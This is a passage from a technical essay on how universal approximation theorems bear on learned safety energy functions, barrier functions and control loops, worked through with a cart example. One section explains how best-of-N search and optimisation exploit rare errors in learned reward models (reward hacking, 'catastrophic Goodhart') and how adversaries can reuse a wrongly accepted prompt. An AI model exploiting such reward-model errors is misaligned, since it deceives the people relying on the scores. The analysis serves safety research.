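If the cart becomes unsafe only at 1.2 metres from the centre, then g = 0.2 and the energy rises with slope 5 between 1 and 1.2 metres. Positions in between belong to neither set, and the threshold determines which of them the system accepts. With a gap of 2 millimetres, the slope is 500, the general size bounds require correspondingly larger networks, and a position error of 2 millimetres can change the energy from 0 to 1.

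When g is zero, the two compact sets share a state, and no function can be both 0 and 1 there. This happens, for example, when a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same hidden state. In the original cart problem, the unsafe set is every position beyond 1 metre. It excludes the boundary at 1 metre, so it is not compact, and its distance from the safe set is zero. The formula then gives 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside it, which is the same discontinuous label as before.

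*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) applies the same idea to classifiers. If examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, some function with local Lipschitz constant 1/r classifies every example correctly, even after any change to the example smaller than r.

Any two finite data sets with no example in common have a positive gap, so this construction always separates them, even if the labels are random. Separating the data is therefore no evidence that the function classifies new states correctly. Suppose a developer has safe examples at 0.2 and 0.9 metres and one unsafe example at 1.9 metres. At 1.3 metres, the nearest safe example is 0.4 metres away and the nearest unsafe one is 0.6 metres away, so the energy is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the function accepts this position, although it is unsafe.

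The data do not determine a unique network either. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) notes that if a one-layer rectifier network has more units than there are data points, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data exactly. The resulting networks can give different outputs between those points. To draw conclusions about new states, the designer needs a claim about whole regions, for example that every position within 10 centimetres of a safe example is also safe. That claim has to come from knowledge of the system.

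### Keeping the state inside the compact set

Some inputs lie in a compact set by construction, such as pixel values between 0 and 255. Positions and speeds have no built-in limit, so a control engineer has to prove that the state remains in the compact set. The proof can look circular, because the controller relies on the network's error bound to keep the state in the set, and the error bound holds only while the state is in the set.

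Sweatland and colleagues, whose network learns a machine's unknown dynamics, avoid circular reasoning by considering the first moment at which the state could leave the safe set. They choose a compact set Ω that contains the safe set and on which the theorem applies. The state starts strictly inside the safe set, so it remains there for at least a short time. During that time the approximation bound holds, and the dynamics are bounded because they are continuous on a compact set. Together these facts give a bound on the error in the network's weights.

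The controller adds the worst-case effect of both errors to the barrier constraint. Any input that meets this stricter constraint also meets the original one for the true dynamics, so the state cannot cross the edge of the safe set while the bounds hold, and it cannot escape to infinity because the set is compact. There is therefore no first time at which the state leaves the set, so the bounds hold for all time.

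The proof assumes that at every state in and around the safe set, some allowed input meets the stricter constraint. Larger error bounds leave fewer such inputs, and if any state has none, the proof no longer applies.

With random disturbances, the conclusion holds only with some probability. *LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) deliberately adds noise to the network's weight update rule so that the system explores more. Its analysis relies on a lemma about a quantity V that combines the tracking error and the weight error, and is valid only while V is below some level m. The lemma's bound on the probability of a large error includes the term V(0)/m, where V(0) is the starting value of V. This term does not shrink with time, so if V starts at 1% of m, the term contributes 1% however long the controller runs.

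*Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (Qi, 2025) studies networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state. The state moves at random and is not bounded. Qi chooses a time horizon T and a failure probability δ, then finds a radius R such that the state stays within R of the origin until time T with probability at least 1 − δ. If the state space has no boundary, the states within R form a compact set. Qi assumes that the optimal value function is continuous, so for any chosen accuracy, some network approximates it that closely on this set.

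Standard theory supports the existence of such a radius under Qi's growth conditions, but the explicit formula in the proof is wrong. For example, a one-dimensional state that starts at 1 and grows without noise at a rate equal to its own value satisfies the conditions. It reaches about 22,000 after 10 units of time, but the formula gives a radius of about 49 for δ = 1%. A designer should therefore derive the radius separately for their own system.

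Even a correct radius covers only one run of limited length. With δ = 1%, about ten of a thousand runs could leave the set, and the approximation bound does not apply outside it.

### What a rectifier network does outside the set

The theorem does not constrain the network's values outside K. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) points out that a rectifier network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear along any straight line from the origin. For wide two-layer networks in a regime where training is mathematically tractable, the paper proves that the output along such a line quickly approaches a linear function once the input leaves the range of the training data. In experiments with other depths and widths, the output became close to linear almost immediately outside that range.

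If that line slopes downwards in an energy function, states get lower energy, and so count as safer, the further they are from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reviews the same effect in classifiers, where rectifier networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. It also warns against guessing how other networks behave from a single unit. A GELU unit, a smooth relative of the rectifier, flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but the GELU network measured in the paper diverged on both sides.

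If K is a simple region such as a box, a designer can compute whether a state lies in K and treat every state outside it as unsafe. This removes the problem of extrapolation, although the system may then stop whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state.

### Whether a valid target exists

A valid barrier function b for control must label states correctly. Every safe state must also have some input that keeps b from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set.

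*Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) gives conditions under which such a function exists. Suppose the safe set is compact, and a smooth function h is nonnegative on the set and negative outside it, with a nonzero gradient on the boundary. If some Lipschitz controller can keep the state in the set, h is itself a valid barrier function, so the designer needs to show that such a controller exists. For example, h(x) = 1 − x² is valid when a motor sets the cart's speed directly.

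Mestres and Cortés give an example of an unbounded safe set that can be described by two functions, only one of which is a valid barrier. They also construct a system on a disc where a valid barrier function exists but no continuous controller satisfies its condition. At every point some input satisfies it, but these inputs form two separate groups. One group is available on the left of the disc and the other on the right, so the controller has to jump between them.

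*On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that some safe systems have no barrier function with the properties that earlier papers assumed. Even when such a function exists, the proof may not show how to construct it. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that smooth functions certifying both safety and stability exist under stated conditions, but states that its proofs are not constructive. A designer who combines such a result with universal approximation knows that a target function and a network close to it exist, but the proofs don't provide either one.

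Limits on the inputs can make a natural safe set impossible to hold. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a method for shrinking it. Take the cart with momentum, consider only the right-hand edge, and suppose that the brakes can slow the cart by at most 5 metres per second every second. The first candidate is h = 1 − x, which falls at the cart's speed v, whatever the brakes do at that instant. The method adds the requirement

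−v + α(1 − x) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function of the designer's choice with α(0) = 0. Choosing α(r) = √(10r) gives v ≤ √(10(1 − x)), which is exactly the speed from which the brakes can stop the cart in the remaining distance. At x = 0.99 the limit is about 0.32 metres per second, so the smaller set excludes the cart that was rolling outwards at 3 metres per second. In general, if no controller can hold the smaller set, the designer can repeat the step with a further requirement.

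Sometimes no part of the track has a valid barrier function. Suppose wind pushes the cart to the right at 2 metres per second and the motor can oppose it with at most 1 metre per second. The cart always moves right at 1 metre per second or more, so it eventually leaves any bounded region. The function |x| is still continuous and still labels every position correctly, and two rectifier units still represent it exactly.

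The theorem guarantees that a network can approximate a continuous target even if the target is wrong. For the braking cart, a suitable energy when v is positive is x + v²/10, with threshold 1. At x = 0.5 and v = 2, the energy is 0.9, so the state is safe. If the track is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the correct formula is x + v²/5, and the same state has energy 1.3, which is above the threshold. A network that matches the dry-track formula exactly is therefore wrong by 0.4 at this state on the wet track, and a larger network would not fix this because the added size can only help it fit the formula the designer chose.

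### Targets in a changing environment

The designer in the cart example could measure the brakes again, but Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that many real systems have no stable formula to find. Although their paper is about whether artificial general intelligence is possible, their objections to universal approximation also apply to safety functions. They list three restrictions: the theorem shows only that parameters exist, it concerns fixed functions on compact domains, and it presupposes that the target is a stable mapping. They argue that organisms and their surroundings form complex systems with open, shifting domains, and that the last two conditions therefore fail.

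Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5% a round. They argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much less regular way, so deployment data will always differ from the training data, and low training error doesn't guarantee low error in deployment.

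Landgrebe and Smith are right about the three restrictions, but non-ergodicity alone does not imply that there is no stable target. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet its rules never change. The lowest possible wealth after two rounds is always 0.36 times the present amount, a continuous function that a network can represent. They accept that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Their case therefore rests on the claim that nobody can obtain adequate models of those systems, which does not follow from the definition of ergodicity.

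A supremum bound is also less sensitive than an average bound to changes in the distribution of states, because it remains valid if rare states become common. It fails when the state leaves K or when the correct energy of a given state changes.

Adding the factor that varies to the state can sometimes make a changing target stable. If the cart measures its braking strength B, the energy x + v²/(2B) is a fixed function of position, speed and braking strength for v ≥ 0. It is continuous on a compact set as long as B stays above some positive minimum. This works when the designer knows which factor varies, can measure it and can bound it. Nobody has a complete list of such factors for a language model that meets new kinds of misuse or changing views of what counts as harmful. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is strongest in that case, and anyone who cites the theorem for such a model has to say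 which target and which period the claim covers.

### Does universal approximation make a network unstable?

In the preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) goes further and argues that universal approximation itself rules out safety. Yao reasons that most smooth functions are full of "catastrophic" points, where a tiny change of input causes a large change of output. Since a universal approximator can approximate such functions, Yao concludes that any useful one must have these points almost everywhere, and that they become more widespread as it grows.

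The conclusion does not follow, because universal approximation is a property of a family of networks. The family contains members close to every continuous function, including very stable ones. For example, a million units with output weight zero can be added to the two-unit network for |x|. The larger architecture can approximate a great many functions, but this network's output still never changes by more than the state does. This contradicts Yao's theorem on safe regions, which, for every universal approximator above some size, puts an upper limit on the size of these regions that shrinks exponentially with the size of the network.

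The extra units can be active without making the network steeper than the target. In the one-dimensional proof, a network that interpolates a target with Lipschitz constant L also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, however many units it has. More units mean more corners, but only the slope changes at a corner, and if the target is smooth, the slope changes less at each corner as the pieces get shorter. Yao's analysis of rectifier networks, by contrast, treats being close to a corner as being close to a catastrophe.

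The appeal to singularity theory has a similar flaw. Yao cites a theorem of Whitney to support the claim that singular points are dense in almost every smooth function. In a typical smooth map from the plane to the plane, the singular points Whitney studied lie along curves, so they are not dense. A typical smooth function with a single output, such as an energy, has isolated critical points, where its slope is zero.

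Yao's numerical bounds are also implausible. The preprint never formally defines the (ε, δ)-safety that its theorem limits. In one example with a two-dimensional input, Yao calculates that a safe network can have a complexity of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, where complexity means something like the number of parameters. Even a constant function with one parameter would be about 36,000 times over that limit. In the formula behind the example, the dangerous share of the input space also grows as the allowed disturbance δ shrinks. This is backwards, because a network that tolerates every disturbance up to 0.01 also tolerates every disturbance up to 0.001.

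Two further arguments in the preprint concern trained networks. One uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to its parameters. In trained networks, the output is millions of times more sensitive to changes in some directions in parameter space than in others, and Yao infers that behaviour must be unstable. But multiplying a rectifier unit's incoming weights and constant by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 greatly changes the sensitivity to individual parameters without changing the output for any state. We therefore can't infer from the spread of sensitivities how the output responds to a change of state.

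The other argument is stronger. Trained networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Yao takes their prevalence as proof that real tasks require unstable functions. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves that when classes are separated, some classifier is both accurate and stable, and it constructs such networks as a proof of concept on some image data sets. Finding such a classifier from limited data is harder. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) works mainly with networks that have a Lipschitz constant of 1, for which robustness guarantees are easy to compute. It reports that learning robust classifiers that also do well on new data remains difficult, and stresses how much this depends on the amount of training data.

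Yao concedes that training favours locally stable solutions, but adds that this does not guarantee stability outside the training distribution. That narrower point is correct, and it applies to any network whose stability nobody has checked.

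## Turning a supremum error into a safety margin

Suppose a designer has a correct continuous target E* and a compact set K that contains every state the system will visit. Suppose they also know, perhaps from a method in a later section, that the trained network differs from E* by at most ε anywhere on K. They can then choose a threshold at which the network never accepts an unsafe state.

### Lowering the threshold

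The network's energy can be too low by as much as ε, so a state with E_θ(x) ≤ c may have a true energy of up to c + ε. To rule this out, the designer accepts only states with E_θ(x) ≤ c − ε. For every accepted state,

E*(x) ≤ E_θ(x) + ε ≤ (c − ε) + ε = c

The margin may make the system refuse some safe states, because the network's energy can also be too high by up to ε. If E*(x) ≤ c − 2ε, then E_θ(x) ≤ c − ε and the system accepts the state. If E*(x) lies between c − 2ε and c, the state is safe but the system may refuse it.

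For the cart, E*(x) = |x| and c = 1. With ε = 0.1, the system accepts a position when E_θ(x) ≤ 0.9. It therefore accepts every position up to 0.8 metres from the centre and none beyond 1 metre. Neither limit can be improved, because the networks |x| + 0.1 and |x| − 0.1 both have a supremum error of 0.1, and they accept positions up to exactly 0.8 metres and 1 metre respectively. With the original threshold of 1, the second network would have accepted positions up to 1.1 metres.

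Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the energy. The function 0.1·|x| with threshold 0.1 describes the same safe set, but an error of 0.1 is as large as the threshold. Then c − 2ε is −0.1, which is below the energy of every state, so the system may reject every state on the track.

Only underestimates of the energy are dangerous. If E_θ never falls more than ε₁ below E*, the threshold c − ε₁ is safe, however much the network overestimates elsewhere. The margin can also vary by state. Given a valid error bound ε(x) for each state, the system can accept x when E_θ(x) + ε(x) ≤ c. Large errors in one region then do not cause refusals in another.

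### When a margin separates safe from unsafe states

The cart loses some safe positions because its safe and unsafe energies meet at the threshold. Suppose instead that every safe state has an energy of at most a and every unsafe state has an energy of at least a + m, where m is the margin. The network then gives safe states at most a + ε and unsafe states at least a + m − ε. If ε < m/2, the threshold a + m/2 accepts every safe state and rejects every unsafe one. If ε = m/2, an unsafe state can receive the same energy as a safe one, but not a lower energy.

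In the version of the cart problem where positions become unsafe only at 1.2 metres, the distance formula has a margin of 1, so any error below 0.5 is acceptable. The formula has a slope of 5, so dividing the four-metre track into 21 pieces brings the interpolation bound Lδ/2 below 0.5, and a small network is enough.

A planner often compares states instead of checking them against a threshold. Let x̂ be the state with the lowest learned energy among the available ones, and let x* be the state with the lowest true energy. Then

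E*(x̂) ≤ E_θ(x̂) + ε ≤ E_θ(x*) + ε ≤ E*(x*) + 2ε

The planner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available state. This holds for any number of candidates and any search method, because the error bound covers every state in K.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Training usually minimises an average, such as the mean squared error. Suppose a network is exact except on one millionth of the states, where its error is 1. Its mean squared error is 10⁻⁶, so its root-mean-square error is 0.001. If the designer subtracts 0.001 from the threshold, the system can still accept a state whose true energy is almost 1 above the limit.

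Random testing is unlikely to find the problem. The chance that 100,000 independent tests all miss the bad states is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. With a million tests, the chance is still about 37%.

If there is a limit on how fast the error can change, the average error also limits the maximum error. Suppose that E_θ − E* changes by at most 2 per metre along the cart's track. A large error at one position then implies sizeable errors nearby, which raise the average. An average absolute error of 0.0005 would limit the supremum error to about 0.09. The dip described earlier has the same average error and a depth of 1, but its slope of 500 violates the assumption.

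This argument is almost useless in high dimensions because a small neighbourhood has a tiny volume. In a ten-dimensional unit cube with the same slope limit, an isolated peak error of 0.1 may add only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the average, which no practical measurement could distinguish from zero.

### What random tests can bound

Passing every test does give evidence of how often the system fails. If the failure rate is p, the probability that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 20 ≈ 3. After 100,000 passes, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.00003. The true rate in the example above is 0.000001, so this bound is correct, but it does not limit how bad a failure can be.

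Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use random tests to choose the threshold. Their network estimates how close a vehicle will come to a collision if it follows the best available controller. The estimate is high for safe states, so its negative is a safety energy function with threshold 0. Starting from N random accepted states, they simulate the controller that the network defines. If any run fails, they lower the energy threshold just enough to exclude every starting state whose run failed. They repeat this with new states until every run in a batch succeeds.

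If they could find the lowest energy of any failing state exactly, every state below it would be safe. With random samples the guarantee is weaker. To show with confidence 1 − β that at most a share p of the accepted states is unsafe, they require

N ≥ (2/p)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

With p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 simulations per batch. Because β enters only through a logarithm, raising the confidence adds relatively few simulations, but halving p doubles the number.

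Lin and Bansal checked the results on a million new states for each system. For three cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine state variables, about five accepted states in a million still led to a failure. For a single car with a well-trained network, 32 did. Both rates are far below the permitted 1,000 in a million. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set in the three-car problem.

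They also tested a deliberately undertrained network. Its worst errors occurred near one heading of the car, but the single correction removed safe states at every heading. When they split the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the recovered safe set grew by 35%.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets the correction using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an error bound from sampled errors. Its guarantee is again a limit on the probability that an accepted state is unsafe.

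### How a search for low energy finds rare errors

These probabilities apply to states drawn at random, but a planner selects the states that best meet its objective. Suppose the cart's planner is designed to move as far right as the energy threshold allows, and the network has the narrow dip at 1.5 metres. With the threshold at 1, the network accepts a strip about 2 millimetres wide inside the dip. A random position on the track has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling in this strip. A planner that checks 5,000 random positions has about a 92% chance of finding the strip, and whenever it does, it chooses an unsafe position, because the strip lies further right than any safe position.

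Language model developers face the same problem with reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score answers. Reversing a reward's sign gives an energy, so an overrated answer corresponds to an unsafe state whose energy is too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, points out that a good fit to the preference data gives no guarantee once a system optimises the learned reward. The optimised model may produce repetitive or overly long answers that score well but that people dislike.

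The simplest such optimiser is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except that it overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points. Its root mean square error is then only 0.1. With N = 100, the returned answer has an average true quality of about 2.5. With N = 30,000, there are about three overrated answers on average, and if there are any, the sampler almost always returns one of them. The average true quality of the returned answer falls to about 0.9, while its average learned reward rises to about 10.

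*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures this rise and fall with real reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement. With the language model and the amount of training data fixed, the fitted curves change smoothly with the size of the learned reward model, which made the peak gold score predictable for each size.

Peak improvement grows slowly with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that for reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak improvement fits a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

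For a fixed mean squared error (MSE), the possible damage grows with the number of answers searched. Suppose that one overrated answer has probability 3/N on each draw, so it appears among N answers about 95% of the time. If the reward model overrates it by h, it contributes 3h²/N to the MSE, so h can be as large as √(N·MSE/3). With an MSE of 10⁻⁶, that is about 0.006 for N = 100 and about 0.58 for N = 1,000,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound of this type, in which the loss of true reward grows at least in proportion to √(N·MSE).

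The danger is greatest when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but still frequent enough for a wide search to find them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues analysed this case in 2024 under the name "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that this is incomplete because even models with different pretraining share some failures, and an ensemble's estimated uncertainty may be only weakly related to its actual error. Another remedy is to lower the score of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that such a penalty can improve on best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions it calls "somewhat strong".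 For an energy function, the penalty resembles the ε(x) term in the correction E_θ(x) + ε(x) ≤ c, except that it is an estimate of the error and may be too small.

### When an average bound is enough

An average bound can be enough when the designer can tolerate a known failure rate and the system meets states in roughly the proportions used for testing. The number of decisions also matters. The simulated car that Didier and colleagues studied makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If one state in a million were bad and the car visited states in the tested proportions, it would meet a bad state about once every 14 hours.

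Some search is acceptable if the designer can limit its effect. Best-of-N can return a bad answer only if at least one of the N candidates is bad, so its failure rate is at most N times the rate for a single draw. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00003 for one draw and 0.00048 for best-of-16. More generally, if no set of states is more than M times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate and the mean squared error each grow by at most a factor of M.

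*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a more favourable result for limited search. It measures a reward model's error by how often the model ranks two typical answers differently from the true reward. If this happens rarely, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves an optimal win rate (the probability that its answer beats an ordinary one). A larger N can still make the result worse, so the paper proposes a variant that penalises answers the original model would rarely give, and proves that the variant's performance does not decline as N grows.

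The win rate is a reasonable measure of the quality of a chatbot's answers but less suitable for safety. It counts how often an answer is better or worse but ignores by how much, so a rare disastrous answer hardly changes it. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small ranking error does not ensure a small loss in average true reward.

When an adversary chooses the inputs, there may be no useful limit M, because if they find one prompt that the energy function wrongly accepts, they can send it every time. A claim that covers adversaries needs an error bound for every input they can produce, or a protection that does not depend on the network's error.

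### Carrying a bounded error through a control loop

The threshold rule classifies a single state as safe or unsafe, but a controller has to keep the system safe over many steps. Didier and colleagues prove what a supremum error implies for the closed loop of controller and system. Their target E*, the car's smallest predicted constraint violation, is zero on the safe set and positive outside it.

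The proof assumes that the network E_θ differs from E* by at most ε on a compact region around the safe set. The researchers show that, outside the safe set, some input always lowers E* within one time step by at least γ(r), where r is the distance to the safe set and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Since the controller cannot evaluate E* in time, it computes the largest drop in E_θ that any input can achieve and allows only inputs that achieve it. From these it picks the input closest to the one the driver or main controller proposed.

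A drop is the difference between two energies, and the network can be wrong by ε on each, so the drops in E_θ and E* differ by at most 2ε. Some input lowers E* by γ(r), so the largest drop in E_θ is at least γ(r) − 2ε. The input that the controller applies achieves this drop in E_θ, and its drop in E* can be smaller by another 2ε. Therefore

E*(next state) ≤ E*(current state) − γ(r) + 4ε

The true energy falls whenever γ(r) exceeds 4ε. The car converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set if ε is small enough, and to the safe set itself if ε is zero. The condition compares energies at successive states and contains no gradient, so the proof needs no bound on the gradient error.

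In the cart example, let E* be the distance by which the cart has overshot the safe set, and suppose the motor can halve this distance in each step, so γ(r) = r/2. With ε = 0.01, an overshoot of r becomes at most r/2 + 0.04 after one step. Repeated steps bring the overshoot towards 8 centimetres or less, and once it is below 8 centimetres it stays there. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 80 centimetres, which is nearly the end of the track. Above ε = 0.125 the limit lies off the track, where the error bound no longer applies.

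A designer can allow for the remaining overshoot by aiming for a smaller safe set. With ε = 0.01, a controller that treats 0.92 metres as the edge eventually keeps the cart within 1 metre. Didier and colleagues similarly suggest tightening the constraints in advance so that the whole neighbourhood satisfies the original ones.

In the simulations, the proposed inputs were chosen to destabilise the car. The learned filter still brought the car back from several starting points outside its permitted region. The version covered by the proof took 4.6 milliseconds on average with the smaller network. The fastest version uses a decrease rule chosen by hand, which may be impossible to satisfy at some states. Because the researchers measured only the average error, the simulations do not establish the ε that the theorem requires.

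*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the proof to outside disturbances such as a gust of wind. The bound on the next energy gains a term that grows with the size of the disturbance. If the error and the disturbances are small enough to keep the system in the region where the bound holds, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on both. Didier and Zeilinger also show that errors near the edge of the safe set matter more than errors far outside it, where the energy can fall further in each step. In a race-car simulation, they therefore trained the network on the cube root of the energy, which gives more weight to small values near the edge.

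The later paper also addresses needless interventions inside the safe set. The original target is zero throughout that set, so any positive error can make a safe state look unsafe. Lowering the threshold by ε does not help, because every safe state then lies in the band between c − 2ε and c, and the system may reject them all. Didier and Zeilinger replace the zeros with negative values that measure the margin by which the car satisfies its constraints.

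They tested the change on a pendulum with networks deliberately too small to fit the data. Inside the safe set, the network trained on the original target made corrections totalling 9.3 times those of the exact filter. The new target reduced this to 3.5 times, and requiring only a fifth of the largest possible drop in energy reduced it further, to 1.35 times.

In the race-car simulation, the car avoided nine obstacles from five starting points, although the controller that proposed its inputs had no information about the obstacles. Checking a proposed input took 0.26 milliseconds on average, and computing a replacement took 37 milliseconds, compared with about 500 milliseconds for the exact method.

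For the pendulum, Didier and Zeilinger also trained a larger network and used random samples to check whether the system stays in the region the training data came from. They report a probability above 99.75% that it does, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. This is useful evidence about typical behaviour, but the remaining 0.25% could include the states a persistent search would find.

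## When the gradient of the energy is used

Didier and Zeilinger's controllers compare the energies of successive states, so a bound on the error in the values is enough. Many other systems use the gradient ∇E, the vector of the energy's slopes along each coordinate. A descent method moves the state a short way along −∇E, the direction in which the energy falls fastest, and some steering methods for language models do this to hidden states. The robot safety layers that Wei and Liu tested also need the gradient, because the energy of a state moving with velocity F changes at the rate ∇E·F. Both uses depend on the gradient error, the largest gap between the gradients of E_θ and E* anywhere on the compact set.

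### Accurate values with wrong slopes

A small supremum error does not limit the gradient error. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) to the cart's ideal energy |x| changes the energy by at most 0.01. But to the right of the centre, it changes the slope from 1 to 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is negative at about 47% of these positions, and descent from them moves the cart outwards.

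The ripple also creates a local minimum every 6.3 millimetres. If the cart starts at 1.5 metres and descends the energy in very small steps, it stops within 6.3 millimetres of its starting point, still about half a metre outside the safe set.

Comparing energies over a longer distance reduces the error in the slope. Between two positions 10 centimetres apart on the same side of the centre, the true energy changes by 0.1 and the learned energy by at least 0.08, in the same direction. In general, the learned energy's average slope over a distance h is wrong by at most 2ε/h.

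A supremum error does limit the gradient error if the difference g = E_θ − E* cannot bend sharply. Suppose that the second derivative of g is at most B in size. Over a step of length h, g changes by at most 2ε, and the curvature accounts for at most Bh²/2 of any departure from a straight line. Hence

|g′(x)| ≤ 2ε/h + Bh/2

The best choice is h = 2√(ε/B), which gives |g′(x)| ≤ 2√(εB), provided that a step of that length fits inside the set. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the slope error is at most 0.2. The ripple has B = 10,000, so the bound is 20, which is consistent with its actual slope of 10. Because of the square root, reducing the value error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10.

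A bound on the gradient error limits the error in the energy values much more directly. If E_θ and E* agree at the centre of the track and the gradient error is at most 0.02, the energies differ by at most 0.04 anywhere on the track.

### The theorem for values and gradients

Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, gives a version of the universal approximation theorem that covers derivatives. For first derivatives, it requires an activation function σ that is continuously differentiable, meaning that its slope exists everywhere and never jumps, and that is not a polynomial. Then:

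For every continuously differentiable function E*, compact set K and ε > 0, there are a width N and parameters θ such that, at every x in K, E_θ(x) is within ε of E*(x) and each partial derivative of E_θ is within ε of the corresponding derivative of E*.

If the target and the activation both have m continuous derivatives, the same statement holds for all derivatives up to order m.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved the first result of this kind in 1990, under a stricter condition. They required the activation to have a continuous derivative, of order m or higher, whose absolute value has a finite, non-zero integral over the real line. This excludes sine, whose derivatives do not decay. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) removed the integral condition for bounded, non-constant activations, so its result covers sine. Pinkus's version does not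 require boundedness either, so it also covers softplus, a smooth, unbounded relative of the rectifier.

The proof first reduces the problem to one variable, as in the proof for values, and then approximates the target's slope instead of the target itself. The derivative σ′ is continuous and not a polynomial, so the ordinary theorem gives a sum of units with activation σ′ that is close to the target's slope. Integrating each unit gives a unit with activation σ, and the integrated sum has nearly the right slope everywhere. On an interval of length ℓ, a slope error of ε adds at most ℓε to the value error, so the values are also close after adjusting a constant.

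The condition on the target excludes some energies that the ordinary theorem allows, such as |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the centre of the track. A smooth network has nearly the same slope just to either side of the centre, so its worst-case gradient error is at least 1, however large the network is. The energy x² with threshold 1 has the same safe set and no corner, so it meets the condition.

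The distance formula for separated sets has corners as well. When the cart is safe up to 1 metre and unsafe from 1.2 metres, the formula's slope jumps from 0 to 5 at the edge of the safe set, where a controller uses it. A smooth network must have a gradient error of at least 2.5 there. The designer can instead set s = (|x| − 1)/0.2 and use the curve 3s² − 2s³ between the two sets. This curve also rises from 0 to 1 and has no corners, but its steepest slope is 7.5 instead of 5.

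### Learned energies in physics

In Hamiltonian mechanics, a state u moves with velocity S·∇H(u), where H is the physical energy of the system and S is a fixed matrix. A Hamiltonian neural network learns H from data and computes the motion from the gradient of H. The approximation problem is the same as for a safety energy function, which measures danger instead of physical energy. An error in the gradient of H becomes an error in the predicted velocity.

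Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, used the 1990 theorem to prove that some network predicts the velocity as accurately as desired, provided the set of states is compact and the velocity is Lipschitz. Their theorem bounds only an average of the velocity error. A safety argument that has to hold at every state needs the supremum version, which bounds the largest error.

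The researchers also consider training that minimises the average p-th power of the gradient error, where p is larger than the dimension of the state. They show that if the training distribution covers the whole region, a small average implies a small supremum error in the energy, though not in its gradient. In an experiment on a wave equation, their learned energy differed from the true one by at most 0.00025 along the true solution.

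Chen and colleagues also write that universal approximation guarantees an arbitrarily small error "by training". The theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve this, but their main analysis concerns trained networks with some remaining error, so it does not depend on the claim.

*Learning deterministic and stochastic forced Hamiltonian systems* (Brantner and Tyranowski, 2026) treats systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, for example through friction or a motor. Its network learns to predict the state one time step later from the present state. The network chains together simple updates. Each update uses the gradients of two small networks, one for kinetic and one for potential energy, together with a third network for the outside force.

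They prove that such chains can approximate the map and its first r derivatives on any compact set, provided that the energy has r + 2 continuous derivatives and the force has r + 1. So even a bound on the error in the predicted states alone (r = 0) requires the energy to have two continuous derivatives. They also assume that every solution exists for the whole time interval, so that solutions starting in a compact set stay in a compact set. The proof divides the interval into short steps, whose number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

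### What rectifier kinks change

The rectifier max(0, z) has no derivative at zero, so the smooth theorem does not cover it. *Representation of practical nonsmooth control Lyapunov functions by piecewise affine functions* (Grüne, Sperl and Chatterjee) gives a version for rectifier networks. If the target has bounded first and second derivatives, some rectifier network matches its value to within ε everywhere and its gradient to within ε wherever the network is differentiable. For a ten-dimensional state, five layers are enough.

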